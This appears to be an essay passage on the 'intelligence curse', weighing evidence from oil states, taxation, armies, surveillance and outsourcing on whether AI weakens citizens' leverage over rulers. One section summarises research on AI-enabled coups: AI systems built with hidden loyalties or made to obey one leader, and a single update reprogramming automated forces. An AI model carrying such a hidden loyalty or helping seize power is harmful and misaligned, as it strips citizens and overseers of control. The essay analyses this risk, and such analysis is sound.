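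Oil seems to have affected politics once governments received the money, as Drago and Laine's theory would predict. This supports part of the argument about AI, but the evidence is mostly about dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil had no average effect on existing democracies, which are the better comparison for most of the places where AI companies are based, though not for China.

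### Norway and other established democracies

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of 12 oil countries with an artificial twin, a mix of several countries without large oil discoveries, chosen so that its record closely matches the real country's in earlier years. On average, the oil countries ended up 8% less democratic than their twins. India and Colombia, which already had high levels of democracy, showed no significant change.

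The main analysis in Masi and Ricciuti's study starts from the peak of oil discoveries, when new finds begin to decline, although Drago and Laine cite it as a study of what happens after a country discovers oil. Masi and Ricciuti expect rulers to guard the remaining oil more closely once they know that less is coming. AI doesn't run out as oil does, so that motive may not apply. Two democracies are also too few to show that established democracies are safe.

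Norway is the most famous success. It had been a stable, independent democracy for more than 60 years when companies found oil there in 1969. It also had honest officials, working courts and newspapers that examined how the government used the money. The state takes most of the profit from oil and invests it in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

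According to Drago and Laine, oil brings in about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest that similar revenue figures in other countries will be a sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold. But Norway shows that a government can get a large share of its revenue from a resource and still serve its people well.

Norwegians still work and pay high taxes on their wages. If they went on strike or stopped paying, the government would be in serious trouble despite its oil revenue. Norway is therefore good evidence that voters can keep control of a windfall, but it doesn't show whether they would keep control if the windfall were nearly all the government's income and they had no work to withhold.

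Venezuela shows the risk of relying too much on elections. It held competitive elections for four decades while it depended largely on oil revenue. After 1999 an elected president, Hugo Chávez, weakened the courts and other checks on his power, helped by an oil boom that paid for popular social programmes.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Dictators with similar amounts of oil money have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades took power. Between 1995 and 2014, each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year.

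| Child deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Average for the region | 32 | 89 |

The comparison somewhat favors Oman, because it began exporting oil in the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea's boom came only in the 1990s. But after more than a decade of oil wealth, Equatorial Guinea still had higher child mortality than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the output of AI models, lists Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That description of Oman is hard to reconcile with these figures.

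Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Oman's sultan, for example, faced such a threat from a Marxist-led rebellion in the 1960s and early 1970s. A ruler with oil money can afford both soldiers and clinics, while a poorer ruler often has to choose between them. Separatist movements don't have the same effect, because welfare won't satisfy people who want their own state.

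In a comparison across many countries, oil states that faced this kind of threat had higher secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't, by about 15 percentage points. The results for primary schools were mixed. Omanis got schools and hospitals but little say in government, much as German workers under Bismarck got insurance but not control of the state.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the intelligence curse. They think rulers could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed, and that AI would help rulers detect future rebels early. Eibl and Hertog expect the benefits to last, because cutting them gives an opposition something to rally around. In Oman, the benefits have long outlasted the rebellion, but Omanis could always rebel again. When protests broke out there in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs. If AI made protest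 futile, a ruler would have much less to fear from cutting benefits.

The Gulf states also cast doubt on the idea that governments are kindest to the people whose work they need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work, can't vote and face deportation if they cause trouble. Citizens contribute much less to the economy but get secure government jobs and generous benefits. The ruling families need citizens' loyalty and can afford to buy it because there are so few citizens.

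### What governments could tax

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines how a government could fund itself as people's work loses its value. In its model, the maximum revenue from taxing labour, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Suppose a government can collect at most half of all wages before people stop working or hide their income. It could then raise 30% of output when labour's share of income is 60%, but only 2.5% when that share is 5%. OECD governments now collect about a third of output in tax.

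Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to turn to taxes on spending, such as value-added tax. A constant tax on spending works like a tax on wages combined with a tax on the wealth people already have, because people pay for purchases out of both. It can still raise money when wages have disappeared. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources, for example to build more AI, and taxes on human spending would miss that part of the economy. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly.

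The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | Today | AI does nearly all the work | AI systems also use most resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | Main source | Negligible | Negligible |
| Taxes on people's spending | Supporting source | Main source | Negligible |
| Taxes on capital | Supporting source | Supporting source | Main source |
| Whom the government most needs | Workers | People with their own money to spend | Whoever controls the AI |

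A government that taxed people's spending would still depend on some people more than others. If it pays a citizen 100 and gets 20 back in tax on what the citizen buys, the citizen still costs it 80, and that money has to come from people who live on their own wealth. The government would have to worry more about losing those people than about losing the citizen.

In a simple version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best tax on AI capital is about 4% a year, a common estimate of how strongly people prefer having something now to having it later. A higher tax would give people more at first but leave less capital to grow. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government wants to benefit its people, and they show that it could find the money to do so. Drago and Laine worry that governments will stop wanting to benefit their people.

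Governments have changed what they tax before. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) compares the possible tax changes under AI to the introduction of modern income tax in the early 20th century and the later spread of value-added tax. Governments made both changes in response to large economic shifts, sometimes late. A delay could matter more with AI, because workers might lose their leverage before governments had new taxes in place to support them.

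### How AI income differs from oil

An AI company can respond to high taxes by running its models in another country. Suppose it makes a profit of 100 in one country and could keep 85 after tax if it moved. The government can then take at most 15 before the company would do better by leaving. An oil company can't take its oilfield with it, which is partly why governments could take nearly all the profit from oil in the 1970s. Data centres are still expensive to move, since they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, and a government can tax sales to its own residents wherever the company is based. But a small country with few data centres and few rich customers would have little power to tax AI companies.

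If AI companies kept most of the income, governments might be more like those of oil states before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross find no strong sign that oil harmed democracy in that period. But governments would have less money to support people who had lost their jobs, and would also have to deal with very powerful companies. Carvalho warns that AI companies could cut off a country's access to AI that its economy needs, which would be the equivalent of calling a national strike. The power to stop production would then have passed from workers to these companies.

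Oil states depend on other people in ways that an AI state might not. They have to sell most of their oil abroad, so foreign governments can pressure them by refusing to buy it. They need engineers and dock workers to export it, and clerks and police officers to run the state. An advanced AI economy might make most of what it needs and automate much of its government, though it would probably still need imported minerals or chips. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries for this reason. Drago and Laine point out that AI gives rulers no such deadline, so in these respects the intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse.

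Citizens of democracies start from a much better position than the subjects of most oil states, because they don't lose the vote when they stop paying income tax. Most British workers had the vote by 1918, but most did not pay income tax until the Second World War. They had, however, long paid duties on beer, tobacco and tea. About 40% of American households owe no federal income tax in a typical year, and their members can still vote.

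People who lose their wages might even vote for more redistribution. If 70% of voters lived on public payments, a party that promised to cut those payments would probably lose badly. AI companies could fund that party's campaign or threaten to leave the country. But as long as elections decide who governs, politicians have a strong reason to look after people who pay no tax, so Drago and Laine's argument is much weaker for a democracy than for a dictatorship.

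Governments could, however, ignore elections more easily. Kulveit and colleagues note that states can collect taxes and keep order only because most people cooperate without being forced to. Today, a president who loses an election and refuses to leave risks strikes and a collapse in tax revenue. If five AI companies supplied most of the government's money and did most of the work, the president would need only the companies to cooperate and officials, police and soldiers to obey.

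## Soldiers, police and surveillance

A president who ignores an election result still needs people to guard the ministries, clear the streets and arrest opponents. Any of them can refuse, desert or do the job badly. A government that needs many soldiers also has a reason to look after the families they come from. AI could reduce this leverage by letting a government use force with fewer people. It could also help a government find its opponents so early that it rarely needs force.

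### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Armies of millions are a recent development and may be temporary. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compared the wartime forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000.

| Century | Average size of forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
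| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, armies could not easily transport supplies, so they mostly took food from nearby farms and moved on before it ran out. A very large army would have starved. France was the first country to make significant military use of railways, in Italy in 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in them was 2.1 percentage points higher. Onorato and colleagues find no such jump after the French Revolution of 1789, to which many scholars trace the mass army.

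After 1970 the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. By then armies could hit distant targets precisely with missiles, so they needed to send fewer soldiers. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners worried that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army west across Europe.

The evidence that railways made armies larger is stronger than the evidence that missiles made them smaller. Countries with more track mobilised more people. This doesn't seem to be because countries planning a war built more track, since governments that expected war tended to take over existing railways instead. There is no similar check for missiles, and the great powers fought few wars after 1970. Nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could also explain why armies shrank.

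Huge armies also needed recruits from richer families. Under Napoleon, a wealthy Frenchman could pay someone else to serve in his place. Most great powers ended such exemptions only after railways had made mass armies possible: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France in 1905. Prussia ended them earlier, in 1813, though many better-off Prussians still avoided service.

### What people got for fighting

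Conscripts who hate their government fight badly, and their families may resist the draft. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that ruling elites therefore began to provide public services and took less for themselves once they relied on conscripts instead of mercenaries. They add that elites used nation-building to make the population more alike, so some of what people got for fighting was propaganda. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reprints their summary.

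Several countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War. In the 1940s, China's Communists took land from landlords while recruiting peasants to fight. Onorato and colleagues point out that equal rights need not mean democracy, since a government can treat all its people equally while giving none of them much say.

Mass war also led to higher taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage argue in other work that this was partly about fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war, people could demand that it "conscript" wealth too. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. The government needed the money, but it could have raised more of it from ordinary people.

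Rulers who could hire foreigners depended less on their own people. In several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, more than four-fifths of the soldiers under Swedish command were foreign. Mercenaries improved a ruler's outside option much as a machine improves an employer's, although they often mutinied when their pay was late. Automated weapons could also improve a ruler's outside option.

Citizens have so far kept the vote after the end of the mass army. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both are still democracies. This is good evidence that political rights can outlast the military need that helped produce them. However, both countries still needed their people as workers and taxpayers.

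### When soldiers refuse to fire

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Where the government used violence against a campaign, defections by its security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. They count only large-scale breakdowns in obedience as defections, not individual desertions.

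One study found that peaceful protest had no significant effect on whether soldiers defected. The researchers had expected it to make defection more likely, since it is easier to shoot at armed rebels than at unarmed neighbours. Defections occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half succeeded without them. In many of the revolutions of 1989, for example, civilians and officials withdrew their support even though the security forces did not defect. A ruler whose soldiers obey can still lose power if officials refuse to run the ministries.

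The figures don't show how much defections help campaigns succeed. Soldiers may change sides because they can see that the government is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth record only whether defections happened by the end of a campaign, and they call their causal claims tentative.

They also acknowledge that their data probably miss movements that governments crushed early. Suppose the data contain 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 53 succeeded, but miss another 50 that the police broke up within weeks. The true success rate would then be about 35%. Alexei Anisin's *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) adds 19th-century cases and others that earlier studies left out, and puts the nonviolent success rate at 48%. Anisin also criticises how researchers classify campaigns in which unarmed protesters riot or fight back. These criticisms weaken the case that peaceful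 methods work better than violent ones, but don't refute the claim that rulers need soldiers who obey.

*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) found no evidence that conscription makes soldiers less likely to use violence against protesters, although people sometimes argue that conscripts protect democracy because they won't attack their own communities. The study covered more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found only weak evidence that soldiers are less likely to use violence when a larger share of the population is in the armed forces. Governments with conscription were more likely to send soldiers against protests. One possible explanation is that rulers can choose which units to send. Even if thousands of conscripts would refuse to fire, a ruler can keep them in barracks and send a loyal brigade.

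A volunteer army gives people fewer occasions to refuse. During the Vietnam War, the United States granted conscientious objector deferments to some 170,000 men, about 61,000 of them in 1971, according to The War Horse. Since 2019 the army has received a dozen or fewer applications a year from serving soldiers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people who object to war seldom volunteer. For the same reason, a volunteer army can fight an unpopular war with less resistance. Volunteers may still object to particular orders. Counsellors who advise troops reported a surge in calls after President Trump sent 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to protests in Los Angeles in 2025.

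Soldiers who refuse to save a ruler don't always hand power to the public. Chenoweth makes this point about Egypt in *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (Dawson College, 2017). The army let President Hosni Mubarak fall during mass protests in 2011, then removed his elected successor in 2013. The generals used their leverage over both presidents mainly for their own benefit.

### How many refusals it takes

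Suppose a ruler has 100 units of soldiers and police and needs 60 of them to hold the capital. If 41 refuse orders, the ruler falls. The table shows what changes as machines replace some units.

| Units replaced by machines | Human units left | Human units the ruler needs | Share of human units that must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 41% |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 51% |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 68% |
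| 60 | 40 | 0 | No share is enough |

As with strikes, people can lose most of their leverage well before machines can do everything. In the third row, the ruler needs only 20 loyal units out of 60, and can probably find them by promoting relatives or recruiting from a favoured region. With fewer people to pay, the ruler can also pay each of them more. The remaining soldiers would have a lot of bargaining power, but they might use it to get rich or take over, and the public would gain little.

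Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers. A head of government might insist on AI systems that obey him personally. Someone involved in building the systems might give them a hidden loyalty. Or a small group might have access to far better AI than everyone else, including those whose job is to stop a coup.

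Automated forces could in principle be safer than human ones. Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Bribes and threats to family, which can sway a soldier, wouldn't work on such a system. But one software update could change how 100,000 machines behave, far faster than a ruler could change the consciences of 100,000 soldiers. The protection therefore depends on the rules about who can make that update and who checks it.

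In late 2026 no major army is close to the last row of the table. Drones now account for much of the killing in Ukraine, but both sides still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers there in 2025. People choose most targets, launch and repair the drones, bring up supplies and hold ground. Software can guide some drones over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the radio link, which reduces the need for a pilot but not for the rest of the crew.

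Controlling a city is harder to automate than destroying a target. Police have to search flats, tell protesters from bystanders and carry people to vans without killing them. Ege Erdil's forecast of laundry-folding robots in 2027 suggests that this work will need people for a while. A government willing to kill large numbers of its own people would need fewer police.

The desk work of repression is much easier to automate than the physical work. In 1989, East Germany's secret police used around 90,000 employees and a large network of informers to watch a population of about 16 million. Much of their work was reading letters, listening to calls and keeping files, which AI systems can now do. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* predicts that advanced AI could in effect assign a brilliant intelligence analyst to watch every person. It also suggests that Soviet workers, who were educated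 and did all the work, failed to use their leverage to win political rights because the state watched and censored every means they had of organising.

### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on AI and protest comes from Chinese local governments. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three kinds of data:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports around the world
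- nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies
- daily records from weather stations near each of 344 prefectures, the districts into which China divides its provinces

The study first tested whether unrest leads security agencies to buy facial recognition. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents in a quarter, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

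Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and bigger police budgets, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate unrest unrelated to such trends. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a given city protest too, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

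It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Agencies buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that normally makes unrest more likely, and found that it had a smaller effect in places that already had more of the technology. A stock one standard deviation larger cut the number of extra protests such weather brought by about a quarter. When agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect.

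AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't significantly reduce the effect of the weather on unrest, so the result doesn't seem to be just a sign that places that buy a lot of AI have more competent governments. Earlier unrest didn't significantly reduce the effect either, so the result doesn't seem to come from a general crackdown after protests. Allowing for police hiring also made little difference to the result.

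The finding is still less certain than the one about purchases. Weather is close to random, but the choice to buy facial recognition is not, so the places that buy it could differ from others in ways that these checks miss. In the simplest version of the test, the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual standard, though adding a control for population strengthens it. News reports also miss some unrest, especially in a country that censors its media. However, censors would probably treat protests, demands and threats differently, and Beraja and colleagues found similar results for all three, which suggests that censorship isn't responsible. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

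A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The table above shows the same change on a larger scale. Fewer officers on patrol means fewer people who might sympathise with a crowd, although desk officers could still refuse to pass on a name.

Surveillance can weaken citizens' bargaining power even if it never leads to an arrest. Suppose 1,000 people would join a protest if each thought the risk of punishment was 1%, but only 50 would join if they thought it was 20%. Facial recognition that raises the perceived risk to 20% would keep 950 people at home, leaving the police with only 50 to deal with. The government would then have less reason to fear a revolt, a threat that helped people win the vote.

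### Can suppliers refuse?

Most governments buy at least some of their AI from private companies, which could forbid certain uses. A company can write limits into the contract, train its model to decline some requests, or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

How much a company achieves by refusing to supply AI to a government depends on the government's alternatives. If the best model is worth 100 to a police force and a rival's is worth 95, the force loses only 5 by switching to the rival's. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse American drone footage after thousands of its employees had protested, and other companies continued the work.

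Chinese security agencies have many suppliers. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies, of which 1,095 had won at least one security contract. In the two years after a first contract from an agency in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. These included products for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably because the agencies pay well and give companies access to data that few others have. A company that refused this work on principle would therefore risk falling behind its competitors in the commercial market too.

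Open-weight models weaken suppliers further, because a government can run its own copy and the developer can't see how that copy is used or switch it off. A supplier has real power over a government only if its model is far better than the alternatives, runs on the supplier's own computers, and is safe from government seizure. Citizens would then have some protection from misuse, but that protection would depend on the judgement of a company they didn't elect.

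### Cheaper persuasion

A government that controls public opinion well has less need for police. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's minds. Small changes cost little, but the cost rises faster and faster as the elite tries to persuade more people.

Suppose the cost of shifting public opinion, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of percentage points moved. A 10-point shift costs $100 million, and a 30-point shift costs $900 million. The elite wants a policy that is worth $400 million to it but has only 20% support. Raising support to 50% would cost $900 million, so the elite gives up. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion by three-quarters, the same campaign costs $225 million and the elite goes ahead. The public initially opposes the policy just as strongly in both cases, but its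 opposition stops the elite only when persuasion is expensive.

In the model, the elite also prefers a divided public because it doesn't know which policy it will want next year. If 80% of people firmly support today's policy, reversing it will be expensive. If opinion is split evenly, the elite can get a majority for either side by persuading a few people. Kunievsky shows that whenever a single elite changes public opinion, it moves opinion towards an even split. Cheaper persuasion makes this happen faster.

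Competition between two elites can leave the public more united. With the original costs in the example, a rival for whom reversing the policy is also worth $400 million can afford to move opinion by 20 points, so the elite in power could protect its policy by raising support above 70%. With cheap AI, the rival could afford to move it by 40 points, and the elite in power would need support of over 90%. AI could therefore make a society either more or less polarised, depending on the costs and on where public opinion starts.

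This is a theory without data, and it leaves out much of what citizens could do. In the model, only elites persuade, and people never learn to distrust them. In reality, an opposition group could use the same tools to answer a campaign, and people who know that AI wrote most of what they read might pay less attention to all of it. That inattention would make persuasion harder, but it would also hurt citizens who had something true and important to tell one another. The model also doesn't assume that the elite is selfish, so it applies equally well to a government that uses AI to persuade people to accept a useful vaccine.

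### Tools for citizens

Technology has often helped protesters too. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media and other communication technologies strengthened protest movements and populist parties. AI could translate a movement's messages, answer new members' questions and organise transport, work that used to take experienced staff. But organisers have to reach strangers, and a message that reaches 10,000 of them will probably reach the police as well.

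Citizens can also use AI to identify the people who repress them. During Belarus's protests in 2020, a software developer demonstrated a program that matched masked riot police to photographs of their faces. An officer who expects his neighbours to find out what he did may be less willing to beat people. The police still have the advantage because they can arrest the people they identify, while protesters can do little more than publish a name.

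Cheap drones have let weaker forces attack from the air. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government dropped explosives from commercial drones, including during an offensive in late 2023 that captured many army posts. The army then bought its own drones and jamming equipment, and later recovered some of the lost ground. Weaker groups can benefit from a new weapon while the army is slow to adopt it, but over time the side with factories and money can usually make or buy more drones and more defenses against them. Armed groups that win may also not be accountable to civilians.

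AI can help auditors find corruption. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to predict which Brazilian municipalities were corrupt from their budgets. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* estimates that audits guided by the model would catch almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. The estimate comes from a simulation using past audits. Officials might learn to disguise their accounts once they knew how the model worked. An independent auditor or court must also act on the results, and a president who controlled both could use the same model to investigate only opponents.

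People also lose leverage when they can't agree on what to ask for. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and picks the one likely to have the widest support. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

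Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided after the discussion. A system like this could help a large movement settle on a few demands quickly. Whoever runs it could also steer the wording, and participants who see only the final statement would find that hard to detect. The experiments didn't test whether agreement gives people more influence, since no government had to act on what the groups decided.

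## How AI changes the position of poorer countries

A poorer country's leverage depends heavily on what it can offer richer ones. Most offer cheap labour, either directly in call centres and software offices or through exports such as clothes. Many also sell raw materials. They can offer foreign companies millions of new customers and the data those customers produce, and some have land and electricity for data centres.

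AI makes some of the things poorer countries sell more valuable and others less. Copper exporters may be able to ask for more because data centres need copper, while countries that run call centres for foreign companies now face competition from chatbots.

### How cheap labour could lose its value

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how AI could make some countries poorer while the world as a whole gets richer. It would do so by worsening their terms of trade, the price of what a country sells relative to the price of what it buys. In their model:

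1. A poorer country has labour but no capital. It makes simple goods, such as textiles, and exchanges them for food and other consumer goods.
2. Richer countries combine the simple goods with capital, which includes machines and workers' skills, to make the consumer goods.
3. A new technology lets companies use more capital and less labour. They adopt it if capital is plentiful enough for this to save money.
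4. World output rises, which increases demand for the poorer country's goods. But a smaller share of that output now goes to labour, which reduces demand for them.
5. If the second effect is larger, the price of the poorer country's goods falls, and the same exports buy less food.

World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and the price of the labour-intensive goods is (1 − α) × Y/L. Suppose the world has 200 units of capital (K), all in richer countries, and 100 units of labour (L), 10 of them in the poorer country. The new technology raises α from 0.4 to 0.5.

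| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 132 | 141 |
| Price of the poorer country's goods | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Poorer country's income | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Richer countries' income | 124 | 134 |

The richer countries gain about 10 and the poorer country loses about 0.8, so the winners could easily compensate the losers. Within one country, a government could tax the winners to do this. But the poorer country's government can't tax capital owners abroad, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that richer countries would volunteer the money.

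The poorer country doesn't always lose. If there are 800 units of capital instead of 200, the same technology raises the price of the country's goods from 1.38 to 1.41, because the growth in world output outweighs labour's smaller share. Losses can also be temporary, because capital that produces more attracts more investment. In a version of the model with only capital and labour, wages normally end up higher than before. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, the owners of that resource may take all the gains and leave workers permanently worse off.

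The same technology could hurt a country that exports shirts and help one that exports copper. But AI can also help companies use fewer raw materials, which would hurt the copper exporter. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their model shows only what could happen.

### A call centre competes with a chatbot

Suppose an American bank would pay $20 for an hour of call-centre work in the United States. A company in Manila spends $4 an hour on its office, equipment and managers, and its workers could earn $2 an hour elsewhere. The company can therefore do the work for as little as $6 an hour, which leaves a surplus of $14 for the bank, the company and the worker to divide.

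| The bank's best alternative | Cost per hour of work | Surplus from using Manila |
|---|---|---|
| American staff | $20 | $14 |
| Expensive AI | $12 | $6 |
| Cheaper AI | $7 | $1 |
| Very cheap AI | $5 | −$1, so no deal |

As in the wage example, the cost of the AI caps the price. At $7, the bank still uses people in Manila, but the Philippines has already lost most of its advantage.

AI can also shrink the advantage when it only helps people work faster. Suppose it lets staff everywhere handle calls in half the time. Calls that used to take an hour then cost $10 with American staff and $3 with Philippine staff, so moving the work abroad saves $7 instead of $14. If the bank spends $8 for the same calls on supervising a distant supplier and protecting customers' data, it will bring the work home. American staff still cost more per hour, but the bank now needs too few hours of work for the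 savings on wages to cover the $8.

### India's software companies

India's IT industry, which earns about $315 billion a year, has so far kept most of its work but has had to charge less for it. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026) reports that clients of one company, Persistent Systems, demand the same work for 25–30% less. Industry executives also say that some customers now use AI to do tasks in-house.

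Contracts have become riskier for the Indian companies. Many used to charge by the hour, so the client paid if the work took longer than expected. They now increasingly charge for results. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), about 80% of the contracts in the division that handles clients' finance, personnel and other business services depend on measured outcomes. According to people familiar with HCLTech's deal with the German utility E.ON, HCLTech gets nothing in the first year, and its later fees depend on efficiency gains. Some companies promise low prices for five to seven years on the assumption that AI will make them 70–80% more productive. If AI raises their productivity more slowly than they assumed, they will bear the loss.

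AI-related discounts reduce the Indian IT industry's total revenue by a much smaller percentage than they take off individual contracts. The bank Nomura expects them to lower revenue by 3–4% in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Clients now save 25–40%, compared with the 15–25% they typically saved when renewing contracts before AI. If a fifth of contracts come up for renewal each year and AI adds 15 percentage points to the usual discount, revenue falls by 3%. Nomura thinks the pressure on prices could start to ease within nine months, because much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. It also expects new AI projects to grow from about 10% of the industry's business to 15–20% by March 2028.

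Smaller Indian IT companies have gained from the change. Clients used to prefer suppliers with huge workforces, but AI makes size less important. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue at two mid-sized companies, Persistent and Coforge, grew by 16% and by a third, while revenue at the four largest grew by only 1–3%. India as a whole can therefore lose less than its best-known companies do.

TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, but hiring has since recovered somewhat. India's top five IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is roughly 1% of their combined workforce. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that the industry no longer needs large numbers of junior engineers. For now, though, HCLTech is still hiring many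 graduates. It took on 6,136 in the September quarter, while its total staff grew by 6,450, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026).

The companies' owners have lost less than one might expect from the price cuts. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS kept an operating margin of 24% and Infosys 21% in the same quarter. A company that accepts 25% less for a project can keep its margin if it also spends 25% less on it, and most of its spending is on staff. So workers may bear much of the cost through slower hiring and smaller raises, even if few lose their jobs.

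### Slower hiring in the Philippines

Philippine outsourcing was still growing in 2025. It employed about 1.9 million people, up from 1.82 million a year earlier, according to the Manila Bulletin (2026), and brought in $40 billion. But Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, shows that growth in jobs has slowed and fallen further behind growth in revenue:

| Year | Revenue growth | Job growth |
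|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |

In July 2026 the association for the Philippines' IT and business process management (IT-BPM) industry lowered its targets for 2028. It had hoped for 2.5 million jobs and now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. At the low end, the industry would employ about 50,000 fewer people than in 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) gives both AI and foreign competition as reasons.

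The old target would have been hard to reach even without AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan calculates that the target would have required jobs to grow by 9.6% a year. The new best case requires about 4%, close to the recent rate. Punongbayan also sees a threat unrelated to AI's abilities in laws that American politicians have proposed to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such law passes.

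The industry's forecasts imply that revenue per worker will rise from about $21,000 in 2025 to between $23,000 and $24,000 in 2028. Whether workers get any of the increase depends on their bargaining power. Philippine law lets employers cut staff quietly by putting them on "floating status", without work or pay, for up to six months. The American company TTEC has allegedly done this to at least 1,500 call-centre employees. Employers often use floating status when a foreign client cancels a contract, so much of the risk of a cancellation falls on workers, who have no say in it. Unions want a law to end the practice.

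### How much poorer countries might gain

AI also makes the economies of poorer countries more productive. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates how much AI could raise output in different parts of the world over ten years, under two assumptions about how much AI improves productivity.

| | GDP gain if AI helps a lot | GDP gain if AI helps a little |
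|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

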